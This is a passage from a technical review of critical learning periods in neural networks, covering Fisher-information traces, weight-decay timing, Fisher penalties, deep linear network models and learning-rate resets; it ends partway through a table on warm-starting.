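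### The trace rises and then falls

Achille and colleagues first tracked the trace of the Fisher information, which is the sum of all the weights' scores, in a ResNet trained on clear images. They measured the true Fisher information, not the empirical version. The trace rose steeply early in training, then fell once test accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy was still rising slowly. A second estimate, which accounts for interactions between weights in the same layer, rose and fell in the same way.

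They then compared this curve with the network's sensitivity to blur, which is the rise in final test error after a deficit of 40 or 60 epochs. They plotted sensitivity against the epoch in which the deficit began. The two curves peaked at the same epochs, which is striking because the trace describes one moment in the training of a healthy network, while sensitivity comes from the final accuracy of many damaged ones. The size of the ordinary training gradients, which depend on the dataset's labels, showed no clear trend.

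However, the match is looser than it looks. To compare the curves, Achille and colleagues fitted the formula

$$F(t) = a\,e^{c\,S(t)} + b$$

where $F(t)$ is the trace at epoch $t$, $S(t)$ is the sensitivity, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are free to take any value. A good fit shows that the two curves rise and fall together, but many quantities with a single early peak would fit about as well. The falling learning rate also makes late deficits less harmful, whatever happens to Fisher information.

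Training on blurred images also changed the trace of the Fisher information, which grew larger than in normal training and stayed larger after the images became sharp. Achille and colleagues suggest that when blur removes the detail needed to classify the images, the network has to memorise their labels one by one, which requires more information.

### Reliance moves between layers

To find out where in the network this information sits, Achille and colleagues turned to their main convolutional network and measured each layer's share of the total. The usual estimate is noisy in this type of network, so they added random noise to the weights and searched for the amount that each weight could tolerate. If $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix holding the variance of the noise on each weight, the procedure minimises

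$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim N(w_0,\Sigma)}[L(w)] - \beta \log|\Sigma|$$

The first term is the average loss under noise, and the second rewards larger noise. Near a minimum of a quadratic loss, the best noise variance for a weight is inversely proportional to the curvature in that weight, so a weight that tolerates little noise gets a high score. But this procedure measures the curvature of the loss on the dataset's labels, which can differ from Fisher information early in training.

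With clear images, most of the Fisher information was in the middle layers (3, 4 and 5). When images were blurred until epoch 100, most of it moved to layers 6 and 7 and stayed there after the blur ended. This makes sense because blur destroys the small and medium-sized detail that the middle layers normally process. When the blur ended earlier, the higher layers' share dropped quickly and the middle layers' share partly recovered.

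Upside-down images, a deficit that does no lasting damage, left the layers' shares unchanged. Replacing the images with random noise moved reliance towards the lower layers, which Achille and colleagues think may be why networks recover better from noise than from blur. The layer measurements are therefore better evidence than the whole network's trace, because they distinguish deficits that do lasting damage from one that doesn't.

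Each layer's share of the total Fisher information still doesn't reflect all the damage. Achille and colleagues describe the lowest layers as "virtually untouched" by blur, but their pictures show that the first-layer filters became smooth and stayed that way. A layer's share can stay the same even if its weights come to compute something different.

### Information plasticity and the bottleneck

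Achille and colleagues call a network's ability to change how much it relies on each layer "information plasticity". In their account, this ability is greatest while the trace is rising and declines as the trace falls. The network can still learn after that, but only within the pattern of strong connections it has already formed. This would explain why a network recovers easily from swapped labels, since it can learn the correct ones without reorganising its layers.

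Achille and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation, in which Fisher information represents the curvature of the loss. Training first takes the network through a narrow, steep-sided passage, where curvature is high, and then into a wide valley, where it is low. If the data change after that, the network is trapped in a valley that suits the old data. They prefer this explanation to the simpler idea that blur pulls the network towards one bad minimum. In that case, they argue, a network would either end up in the minimum or escape completely, whereas the damage grows smoothly with the length of the deficit.

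The picture is hard to test with their measurements. Curvature along one training path can show that the network crossed a steep region, but not that another valley lay beyond a different passage or that the network could no longer reach it. They also found that networks damaged by blur end in sharper minima, but suggest that this sharpness may be a by-product of early training rather than the cause of poor accuracy.

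### A trace can fall without any forgetting

Achille and colleagues interpret the falling trace as a "forgetting" phase, in which the network discards irrelevant information and prunes redundant connections. But the trace also falls when a network simply becomes more confident. A network with only two weights is enough to show the whole rise and fall. Let it multiply an input of 1 by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and give the answer "yes" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-ab})$. Its Fisher trace is

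$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = p(1-p)\,(a^2+b^2)$$

If the correct answer is always "yes" and both weights start at 0.1, gradient descent keeps them equal as they grow:

| Each weight | Probability of "yes" | Loss | Fisher trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 1.24 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 2.50 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The Fisher trace rises about ninetyfold because larger weights amplify each other's effect on the output, then falls by about 95% because $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the prediction becomes certain. Yet the network has forgotten and pruned nothing, and each weight always accounts for exactly half of the trace.

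Real networks behave similarly. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) explains why the largest curvature drops late in training with the usual classification loss. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, it can lower the loss further just by scaling up its last layer, which flattens the loss around each example. Meanwhile, the slopes of the network's raw output tend to keep growing. The trace can therefore fall late in training even as the output comes to depend more strongly on the weights.

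Comparing networks at the same epoch can mislead for the same reason, because one may have made more progress than the other. *Loss-Parameterized Fisher Width Along Learning Trajectories* (Ky, 2026) compared training runs at equal loss instead. In a logistic regression with 30 inputs, an overall measure of the Fisher matrix's size differed by no more than about 1% across four training algorithms. In a network with two hidden layers, however, Adam followed a clearly different curve from gradient descent. So the loss accounts for much of how the trace changes during training in simple models, but not for all of it in deeper ones. It is unclear whether the loss accounts for the higher trace under blur, because Achille and colleagues did not compare their networks at equal loss.

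### Weight decay matters early

*Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) provides further evidence by varying when a network trains with weight decay, which usually improves accuracy on new data. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with weight decay throughout had a test error of about 5%. Switching weight decay off after epoch 100 made no measurable difference, but switching it on only at epoch 50 raised the error to about 7%, even though the network then trained with it for the remaining 150 epochs.

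They also applied weight decay for only 50 epochs at a time. Compared with no weight decay, accuracy rose by 1.92 points when this window began at the start of training, 1.39 points when it began at epoch 25, and only 0.24 points when it began at epoch 50. The size of the weights still changed considerably whenever weight decay was turned on or off, even when accuracy barely improved. The effect of data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of the images, depended much less on timing.

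Golatkar and colleagues then compared each network's Fisher trace with its final accuracy. The correlation was 0.92 for the trace's peak during training, but only 0.29 (not statistically significant) for its final value. This suggests that scores from a finished network can miss effects of early training. But here a higher peak went with better accuracy, whereas blur had raised the trace and lowered accuracy. Golatkar and colleagues note the conflict and suggest that curvature may be harmful if it is too low or too high.

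The peak trace may correlate with accuracy without improving it. Early weight decay raised both, so they would correlate across these networks even if neither affected the other. The effective learning rate (the learning rate divided by the squared size of the weights), averaged over the first 100 epochs, correlated with accuracy slightly more strongly than the peak trace did, at 0.96. Averaged over the last 100 epochs, its correlation was 0.85.

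### Penalising the trace directly

In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021) found the opposite relationship. They trained image classifiers with different learning rates and recorded the trace of the Fisher information matrix when the training loss crossed a fixed threshold, which happened between epochs 2 and 7. Networks with a lower learning rate had a larger early trace and did worse on new images. Differences in training progress don't explain this result, because the traces were measured at equal loss. The traces of the Fisher matrix and the Hessian were strongly correlated during training, which supports using the Fisher trace as a measure of curvature.

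They then tested whether a smaller trace improves accuracy. Their "Fisher penalty" adds the following term to the loss for each batch of $B$ images:

$$\alpha\left\|\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(x_i,\hat y_i)\right\|^2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one image and $\hat y_i$ is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. With labels drawn this way, the expected penalty is $\alpha/B$ times the Fisher trace. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the penalty raised accuracy at a low learning rate from 52.57% to 56.73%, higher than the 54.67% that the network reached at its best learning rate without the penalty. The timing mattered too. On two other datasets, starting the penalty late left accuracy clearly lower, although a short delay seemed to help a little.

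This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the penalty changes more than the trace. On TinyImageNet, the network with the penalty fitted only 81% of its training images, compared with nearly 100% without it. Jastrzębski and colleagues also tried penalties on other gradients, and the results don't follow the trace closely. The table gives the highest trace after the first epoch and the final test accuracy in per cent, for the VGG-11 network on CIFAR-100 and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

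| Training | VGG-11: peak trace | VGG-11: accuracy | Small network: peak trace | Small network: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 148.2 | 36.9 | 52.1 | 71.3 |
| Same, with a penalty on the gradient for the input pixels | 103.0 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 75.7 |
| Same, with a penalty on the ordinary gradient | 58.5 | 47.4 | 25.0 | 75.7 |
| Same, with a penalty on the gradient for random labels | 63.0 | 48.3 | 25.4 | 79.8 |
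| Same, with the Fisher penalty | 64.9 | 49.9 | 19.6 | 79.7 |
| Best learning rate, no penalty | 50.9 | 45.9 | 24.2 | 76.9 |

Every penalty lowered the peak trace and raised accuracy. But in the small network, reducing the peak from 52.1 to 48.0 improved accuracy as much as reducing it to 25.0. In VGG-11, the penalty that gave the lowest peak also gave one of the lower accuracies. A very large early trace seems to indicate that final accuracy will be lower, but its exact size doesn't predict final accuracy well.

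Jastrzębski and colleagues think the penalty works by slowing memorisation. If an image has a random label and the network is still guessing, the expected squared size of the image's gradient equals its contribution to the Fisher trace. Penalising the trace therefore slows learning on such images, which the network usually learns after the correctly labelled ones. When the researchers gave a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training images random labels, the penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%. This fits Achille and colleagues' suggestion that blur raises the trace by forcing the network to memorise.

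The evidence from reinforcement learning is less convincing. Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, studied primacy bias, in which an agent relies too heavily on its earliest experiences. They saw the same rise and fall in the Fisher trace and tried to counter the bias by regularly adding noise to the weights, most of it to those with the lowest Fisher scores. This lowered the trace in the part of the agent that estimates future rewards. The average return rose from 69 to 137 on a simulated humanoid task and from 583 to 873 on a four-legged robot task, but fell from 267 to 148 on a hopping task. Random noise that ignored the Fisher scores also did better than no noise on the hard tasks, so the gains are only weak evidence for the role of the trace.

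### The raw score depends on units

As we saw with EWC, rescaling weights can change their Fisher scores without changing what the network computes. If a weight $\theta$ becomes $\theta' = c\,\theta$ and the rest of the network compensates, the slope changes by a factor of $1/c$ and the score by a factor of $1/c^2$:

$$F' = \frac{F}{c^2}, \qquad F'\,(\Delta\theta')^2 = \frac{F}{c^2}\,(c\,\Delta\theta)^2 = F\,(\Delta\theta)^2$$

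The second equation shows that EWC's penalty is unaffected, because it multiplies each score by the squared change in the weight. The trace does change, because it sums the scores without that factor. If two weights in successive layers each have a score of 1, multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 raises the trace from 2 to about 100 and cuts the first layer's share of it from 50% to 0.01%.

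*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) gives the rule for the whole matrix and notes that these rescalings can make the trace of the Hessian arbitrarily large or small. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) therefore proposes removing their effect before measuring flatness.

This problem arises in practice because most of the networks in these experiments use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's weighted sum to a standard spread. Multiplying all the incoming weights of such a unit by the same number has almost no effect on its output, so the size of the weights can drift during training with little effect on what the network computes. The main network of Achille and colleagues has batch normalisation in its convolutional layers, so some of the shift from middle to higher layers could reflect changes in the size of the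 weights. Multiplying each weight's score $F_i$ by the squared weight $\theta_i^2$ before summing would remove this effect, because $F_i\theta_i^2$ doesn't depend on the scale.

The raw trace still matters for training, because gradient descent moves the raw weights, and high curvature in a direction limits how large a step it can safely take. But the trace is a doubtful measure of how much the network relies on one layer compared with another.

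### Why the signs conflict

Each study changed something different about training, and each change affects the trace in its own way:

| What differed between networks | What a higher trace went with |
|---|---|
| Blurred or clear images (Achille and colleagues) | Lower accuracy |
| Timing of weight decay (Golatkar and colleagues) | Higher accuracy, for the peak trace |
| Learning rate (Jastrzębski and colleagues) | Lower accuracy |
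| Strength of a penalty on the trace itself (Jastrzębski and colleagues) | Lower accuracy, though not consistently |

Weight scale can explain much of the conflict between the second and third rows. In a network with batch normalisation, halving the weights leaves the outputs unchanged but quadruples the Fisher trace. It also quadruples the effective learning rate, because each step is larger relative to the weights. Early weight decay shrinks the weights, so it should raise both. A higher learning rate also raises the effective rate, but it lowers the trace, because large steps drive the network out of steep regions. On this explanation, larger effective steps early in training improve accuracy in both studies, and only the effect on the trace differs.

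This can't be the full explanation, because Golatkar and colleagues found that weight decay also had to be applied early in networks without batch normalisation, where the weights are less free to change size. They did not report how the peak trace related to accuracy in those networks, which would be a useful test.

None of the three papers tested whether the trace of the Fisher information causes critical periods. Only the penalty experiments were designed to change the trace, and they didn't use blurred images. One test would be to apply the Fisher penalty while the images are blurred. If the high trace causes the damage, the network should then recover once the images are sharp.

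### Early curvature in other networks

Newer work casts doubt on whether the rise and fall happens in training generally. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises research on the largest curvature in any direction, which often falls briefly, levels off and then climbs to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Above that limit, gradient descent overshoots. For the two learning rates that Jastrzębski and colleagues used on TinyImageNet, 0.0316 and 0.001, the limit is about 63 and 2,000. It applies to gradient descent on the whole dataset and holds only loosely for small batches, but it explains why a low learning rate allows such high curvature, and so why the height of the peak depends partly on the learning rate the experimenter chose.

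Curvature follows a different course in language models. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 million and 170 million parameters. Curvature was very low at the start, jumped after the first update, and then fell rapidly. When they moved the weights in a random direction, the loss rose less steeply the longer the model had trained. On average, the curvature in a random direction is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so this test is close to what Achille and colleagues measured. Zhou and colleagues use the result to explain why developers raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Without this warm-up, the steps are too large for the steep region, and the loss spikes.

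If the rise of the trace marked the critical period, the period would end almost immediately in these models. That seems unlikely, although Zhou and colleagues did not test any deficits. More likely, the match between the trace and sensitivity to deficits depends on the type of network and how it trains.

Researchers also disagree about how much early training determines the final curvature. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained two copies of a network for 20 epochs, one with a low trace and one with a high trace, and then continued each copy eight times with identical settings. All the runs continued from the high-trace copy ended in sharper minima. But *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that the last part of training, when the learning rate falls, also strongly influences the final curvature. It therefore recommends waiting until that part to apply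 a method that seeks flat minima, which brings much of the benefit with less computation.

### The same trace with different weights

Even a perfect match between the trace and the critical period would not identify the important weights. A trace of 100 could come from 100 weights with a score of 1 each or from a single weight with a score of 100. It could also stay at 100 from one epoch to the next while the weights contributing to it changed completely.

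Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that the full distribution of curvatures is more informative than any single number such as the trace. They trained networks on hundreds of tasks in turn until the networks could no longer learn new ones. Before this happened, curvature at the start of each new task had vanished in most directions and remained substantial in only a few. This loss of plasticity builds up over many tasks, so it may not have the same cause as a critical period.

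Ky's analysis writes the Fisher matrix as its trace, which gives the total sensitivity, multiplied by a matrix with trace 1, which shows how that sensitivity is distributed. Information plasticity is a claim about the distribution, since it concerns which connections the network relies on. But the curve that matches the network's sensitivity to blur shows only the total, and the layer shares describe the distribution only coarsely. The overlap measure that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used to compare two tasks could also compare two epochs of one training run. A high overlap between epoch 60 and the end of training would show that the pattern of scores had largely settled by epoch 60, while a low overlap would count against the idea that early training fixes the pattern.

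## Why would early training fix which parts of a network are used?

Fisher information can show when a network's reliance on its different parts stops changing, but not why. Ordinary networks are too complicated to solve on paper, so *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) studies deep linear networks, which are much simpler. An early deficit still has a lasting effect in these networks, even though they train at a constant learning rate and have no units that can get stuck at zero.

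### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no non-linear function between them. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network computes

$$y = W_D \cdots W_2 W_1\, x$$

where the depth $D$ is the number of weight matrices. Multiplying the matrices together gives a single matrix that does the same job, so the extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute. They do change how it learns, because the slope for each weight depends on the weights in the other layers.

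Take two layers with one weight each, and let $s$ be the value that their product $w_1w_2$ should reach. The slope of the squared-error loss with respect to $w_1$ is $-w_2(s - w_1w_2)$, so $w_1$ hardly moves while $w_2$ is small, and vice versa. The product stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly as each weight speeds up the other, and levels off at $s$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the full curve. If the two weights start equal and their product starts at $u_0$, then

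$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

where $\tau$ is a unit of time set by the learning rate. With $s = 1$ and $u_0 = 0.001$, the product takes about 2.4 units to reach 10% of its final value, and only 2.2 more to reach 90%. With $s = 2$, it gets halfway in 1.9 units instead of 3.5.

Larger networks learn in the same way, one feature at a time. A feature here is one of the independent parts that any matrix can be broken into. Each part turns one input pattern into one output pattern, and its singular value is its strength. In Kleinman and colleagues' main task, the inputs stand for eight objects and the outputs for fifteen properties. All the objects share one property, and each of the others belongs to half of the objects, a pair or a single object. The network first learns what all the objects share, then what separates the halves, and last what distinguishes single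 objects.

### Two pathways for the same job

The network can instead have two separate chains of layers, pathways A and B, which receive the same input and add their outputs together. *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) introduced this model, and Kleinman and colleagues used it to represent two eyes. Pathways A and B contribute amounts $K_a$ and $K_b$ to a feature of strength $s$. The network has learned the feature once $K_a + K_b = s$, however the sum is divided between them.

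Suppose that every layer in a pathway has the same scale $q$ for this feature, so that $K = q^D$. The slope for one layer is the product of the other $D-1$ layers times the remaining error, which gives

$$\tau\frac{dq}{dt} = q^{D-1}\,(s - K_a - K_b)$$

Since $dK/dt = Dq^{D-1}\,dq/dt$ and $q = K^{1/D}$, the pathway's contribution grows at the rate

$$\tau\frac{dK}{dt} = D\,K^{2-2/D}\,(s - K_a - K_b)$$

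The last factor makes the pathways compete. A's contribution reduces the error that drives learning in B, and both stop learning once they together account for the feature. The factor $K^{2-2/D}$ speeds up learning more in whichever pathway has already learned more of the feature.

Dividing by $K$ gives the relative growth rate, which is proportional to $K^{1-2/D}$. Let $s = 1$, and suppose that A has reached 0.1 while B is at 0.01:

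| Depth | A's relative growth rate, as a multiple of B's | A's final share | B's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 98% | 2% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 98% | 2% |

At depth 1, both pathways grow by the same amount at every step, so A's lead stays at 0.09. At depth 2, A stays exactly ten times as large as B. In deeper networks the ratio grows, to about 42 at depth 3 and 61 at depth 4.

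### Why the timing of a block matters

The final shares follow from a quantity that Shi and colleagues showed to be constant during training. At depth 4, this quantity is the difference between $1/\sqrt{K_b}$ and $1/\sqrt{K_a}$. By the growth equation, $1/\sqrt{K}$ falls at a rate of twice the remaining error in every pathway that is training, so the difference changes only while one pathway is blocked.

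Suppose both pathways start at 0.01, so $1/\sqrt{K}$ is 10 for each, and B is blocked for one unit of time. Almost all of the error remains during the block, so A's $1/\sqrt{K}$ falls to about 8 while B's stays at 10. This gap of 2 then persists, and A ends up with about 89% of the feature. If both pathways start at 0.0001 instead, A's $1/\sqrt{K}$ falls from 100 to 98 and the final split is the same. But learning 90% of the feature now takes about 50 units of time instead of 5, so blocking B for only 2% of that time is enough to determine which pathway the network mainly uses.

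If the same block comes after the network has learned 98% of the feature, with each pathway at 0.49, only 0.02 is left to learn. Even if pathway A learns all of it, the split is 51% to 49%. In this model, the effect of a block depends on how much error remains during the block.

Kleinman and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations. In one set with very small starting weights, blocking B for the first 5 epochs shifted the feature towards A, and the shift was larger in deeper networks. Blocking B for 10,000 epochs, starting at epoch 500,000, made almost no difference.

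The block may make late deficits look more harmless than they are. It stops B's weights from changing but still counts B's output towards the total. Covering an eye would remove that output, leaving A with an error to correct. At depth 4, a long late block that removed B's output would raise A's contribution from 0.5 to 1. When B's output returned, the total would be too high, and both contributions would shrink until A supplied about 64% and B 36%. An equally long block at the start, with both pathways at 0.01, would give A about 99%. Early blocks would therefore still matter more, but the effect of late ones would no longer be negligible.

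### A separate window for each feature

To check the equations, Kleinman and colleagues trained a two-pathway network with four layers per pathway and 100 units per layer on the eight-object task. They blocked B for 150 epochs at different times:

| Start of the block | Result |
|---|---|
| Epoch 0 | A learned every feature |
| Epoch 400 | A learned the four weakest features, and the pathways shared the rest equally |
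| Epoch 750 | The pathways shared every feature equally |

Each feature has its own critical period, which ends when the network has learned that feature. These periods last longest for weak features.

Another experiment shows that the blocked pathway can still learn. Kleinman and colleagues blocked pathway B for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented pathway A from representing the second-strongest feature. After the block ended, B learned only that feature. They modelled the experiment on a 1972 study by Guillery, who closed one eye of young animals and damaged a small area of the other eye's retina. The deprived eye later took over only the part of vision that the damaged area would have served.

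In the bottleneck account by Achille and colleagues, a network loses the ability to reorganise. Here B's weights can still change, but no error remains to change them. The Fisher trace doesn't mark the sensitive period in this model either. With a squared-error loss, the Fisher score of one layer's weight is the slope $q^{D-1}$ squared, or $K^{2-2/D}$. Summing over the $D$ layers gives $D\,K^{2-2/D}$, the same factor as in the growth equation, so a pathway's learning speed equals its Fisher trace times the remaining error. As the pathways grow from small weights, the trace only rises, and it is highest when a block no longer has any effect. A network can therefore have a critical period without the rise and fall in the Fisher trace that Achille and colleagues observed.

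### When early training harms accuracy

In the two-pathway model, a block never harms accuracy, because the network ends up computing the same thing whichever pathway it uses. The model can help explain why units came to ignore one input in Kleinman and colleagues' multisensory experiments, but not why a network makes more mistakes. To study the mistakes, they used matrix completion, in which a program is given some entries in a table and has to fill in the rest.

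The task is possible only if the table has a simple structure, meaning a low rank. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A 100-by-100 table has 10,000 entries, but if its rank is 5, about 975 numbers determine all of them. Deep linear networks that start from small weights tend to find low-rank answers even when nothing requires them to, and *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) found that depth strengthens this tendency. This happens because the same factor $K^{2-2/D}$ applies to each singular value, making large ones grow faster than small ones.

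Kleinman and colleagues first trained networks on a table of rank 10 for varying lengths of time, then for 30,000 epochs on a table of rank 5. They used the same 2,000 positions in both tables. Longer pretraining on the first table led to larger errors on the second in networks of depth 2 and 3, but not depth 1. Pretraining on a table of rank 2 or 5 did no harm.

The depth-1 result isn't evidence of robustness, because a depth-1 network can't fill in the table with or without pretraining. It adjusts only the entries in its training data and leaves the others at their random starting values. Its average squared error was 0.795 even when it trained only on the final task, compared with 0.053 at depth 2 and 0.0001 at depth 3.

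The harm also depended on the amount of data. With 3,000 or 4,000 visible entries, pretraining had no lasting effect. At depth 3 with 4,000 entries, the network always ended with exactly five singular values above zero. With 2,000, it recovered if the switch came before it had learned many features of the first table, but if the switch came later, it kept some of those features. With so few entries, many tables fit the visible numbers, so a network can keep old features and still reach zero training error. More entries rule out those tables, so training has to remove the old features.

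Too little data in the first phase had a similar effect. Networks that first trained on 1,000 entries of a table and later on 1,500 entries of the same table did worse than networks that trained on all 1,500 from the start.

### Does depth make the harm worse?

Kleinman and colleagues conclude that pretraining harms deeper networks more, but they measure each network's error relative to its error without pretraining. This exaggerates the effect of depth. If error rises by 0.0009, that is a tenfold increase for the depth-3 network, whose baseline error is 0.0001, but an increase of less than 2% for the depth-2 network, whose baseline error is 0.053.

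Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained networks of depth 2 to 5 first on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 table and then on 3,000, continuing each phase until the loss fell below a fixed threshold. The harm was greatest at depth 2 and largely absent in the deeper networks. Shin and Yun point out that Kleinman and colleagues measured relative error and stopped training after a fixed number of epochs.

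The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Kleinman and colleagues also found no harm at depth 3 when they used 3,000 entries. Shin and Yun added entries from the same table, whereas the rank-10 experiment switched to a different table. It is still unclear whether depth worsens the harm when data are scarce and every network trains to convergence.

Shin and Yun also proved that the harm can occur at depth 2, using a two-by-two table. Suppose all four entries are 1, so the table has rank 1. The network is first trained on only the two diagonal entries, and from a suitable starting point it learns a table with 1s there and 0s elsewhere, which has rank 2. When a third entry is added to the training data, the network's prediction for the fourth, which should be 1, becomes negative and stays negative. A network trained on all three entries from the start, with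 very small initial weights, tends towards the correct answer. The two networks have the same number of weights and end on the same data, and differ only in their history.

### Importance as an accident of history

Either pathway could have learned any of the features, so the task doesn't explain why A's weights matter more than B's. Shi and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network from two different random starting points, without blocking either pathway. The strongest features were mostly concentrated in one pathway or the other, but not always the same one. If the layers were infinitely wide, the pathways would share every feature equally, but in a finite network, small random differences at the start grow until one pathway dominates.

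Fisher scores magnify the difference. In the four-layer example that began at 0.1 and 0.01, A ends with 98.4% of the feature and B with 1.6%. Each weight's score is $K^{2-2/D}$, or $K^{1.5}$ at this depth, so A's weights score about 470 times as high as B's. If the block had affected A instead, the scores would be reversed. The scores correctly describe the trained network, which would fail without A, but they don't show that the task ever required A's weights in particular.

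The same history can determine whether EWC works. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with two hidden units on a task that needs only one, then on a second task. When the two units' output weights started unequal, one unit tended to learn the first task by itself. EWC could then protect that unit and leave the other free to learn the second task, and several penalty strengths worked well for both tasks. When both units had learned the first task equally, their weights had equal importance scores, so a strong penalty prevented the network from learning the second task and a weak one let it forget the first. A network's starting weights can therefore determine how useful its importance scores are later, even if they don't affect how well it learns the first task.

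### What the model leaves out

The equations assume very small training steps, and larger steps can reverse the outcome. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that single-pathway solutions have high curvature. For a feature of strength 1 at depth 4, the curvature is 4 if one pathway supplies the whole feature and about 2.8 if two share it equally. At a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.6, the stability limit on curvature, $2/\eta$, is about 3.3, so only the equal split is stable.

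In Kim and Lee's simulations, one pathway at first took over the feature, as the equations for small steps predict. The weights then began to oscillate, and the feature gradually spread back to the other pathway. The same thing happened in a three-layer network with a non-linear function between layers. Kim and Lee didn't test temporary deficits, but if their mechanism works on any unequal split, a high enough learning rate should also undo much of the effect of an early block.

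Noisy gradients can also change the outcome of matrix completion. *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) proves that a linear network with more than two layers, trained with weight decay on randomly chosen entries, can jump from a high-rank solution to a low-rank one but never back, if the learning rate and weight decay are small enough. Training could therefore eventually remove the leftover features of an earlier task, though Wang and Jacot warn that the wait can be "absurdly large". In a test on a 2×2 matrix, all five networks of depth 4 jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five of depth 3 did.

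Leaving out non-linear functions seems to matter less, at least on small tasks. Kleinman and colleagues repeated the block experiment with two common non-linear functions and found nearly the same pattern. With one of them, a block in the middle of training also slightly affected features the network had already partly learned. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) develops a theory of networks that use this function, based on linear networks with gates that switch pathways on and off. The block experiments all used the eight-object task rather than photographs or text.

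The deficits are also artificial. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes these critical periods to "manufactured defects" in one half of the network, which the other half compensates for. It distinguishes these periods from a loss of the ability to train that affects the whole network.

Blur is harder to explain this way because it affects the whole image and leaves no healthy pathway to take over. The same reasoning might apply if coarse and fine features compete as the two pathways do. A network that has fitted its training images using coarse shapes would have little error left to drive the learning of fine detail. One could test this by measuring how much training error remains when the images become sharp, and checking whether networks with more error at that point recover better.

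## Is the damage permanent, and do all networks show it?

Achille and colleagues write that a network cannot overcome the effects of a deficit during the critical period, "no matter how much additional training is performed". Later work makes it useful to separate three claims:

- An early deficit lowers final accuracy if the rest of training follows its planned schedule.
- Nothing later in training can undo the damage.
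- Every system that learns has critical periods.

Several groups have reproduced the loss of accuracy under a planned schedule. But the damage is not always permanent, since resetting the learning rate repairs most or all of it in an image classifier. The effect also does not seem to be universal, since language models can learn a second language about as well late as early. Achille and colleagues claimed only that critical periods "can emerge naturally" in learning systems.

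### Resetting the learning rate

In the main blur experiment, the learning rate falls while the images are blurred, so a longer deficit leaves smaller steps for the 160 clear epochs that follow. A rough measure of how far a network can still move is the sum of the learning rates over those epochs. The table works this out for the original schedule:

| Blurred epochs | Learning rate when clear images begin | Sum over the clear epochs, compared with no blur |
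|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.015 | 30% |
| 60 | 0.008 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 5% |
| 140 | 0.0007 | 1.4% |

The networks have equal amounts of clear data but very unequal chances to change in response to it.

Pawlak removed this handicap by resetting the learning rate to its initial value, 0.1 for ResNet-18, when the deficit ended. This almost closed the gap in final accuracy for blur, and closed it completely for networks that had first trained on 1,000 clean images. Networks recovered better when the restart rate was higher. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of deficit widened the gap, because that rate is far below the 0.054 or 0.030, approximately, that the ordinary schedule would have used at those points.

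These results strengthen the doubt about the original control, in which blur still did lasting damage at a constant learning rate of 0.001. Summed over 160 epochs, that rate comes to 0.16, about a tenth of the total for the unblurred network in the main experiment. That may be too little for any network's weights to change much. Pawlak suggests that a low rate traps the network in a narrow region of the loss. That suggestion fits Kim and Lee's finding that large steps can spread a feature back across two pathways after one has taken it over. A cleaner test would keep the rate constant and high during the deficit and after it.

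Pawlak used one network and one dataset and did not report how much the results varied between runs. A small gap also remained after blur. Pawlak also says that resets help less when only some classes had the deficit, but shows no comparison to support this. Still, one clear case of recovery refutes the claim that additional training can never help.

### Repair or a fresh start?

Pawlak treats early training on a small clean dataset as another kind of deficit. This connects critical periods to a practical problem with warm-starting, which means continuing to train an existing network when new data arrive instead of starting again from random weights. Warm-starting should save time, but Ash and Adams (2019) found in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* that it makes networks less accurate on new images.

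They trained each network on half of a dataset until it converged, and then on the whole dataset. A second network trained on the whole dataset from random weights. The table gives accuracy on held-out images, in per cent:

| Network and training method | Dataset | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 51.7 |
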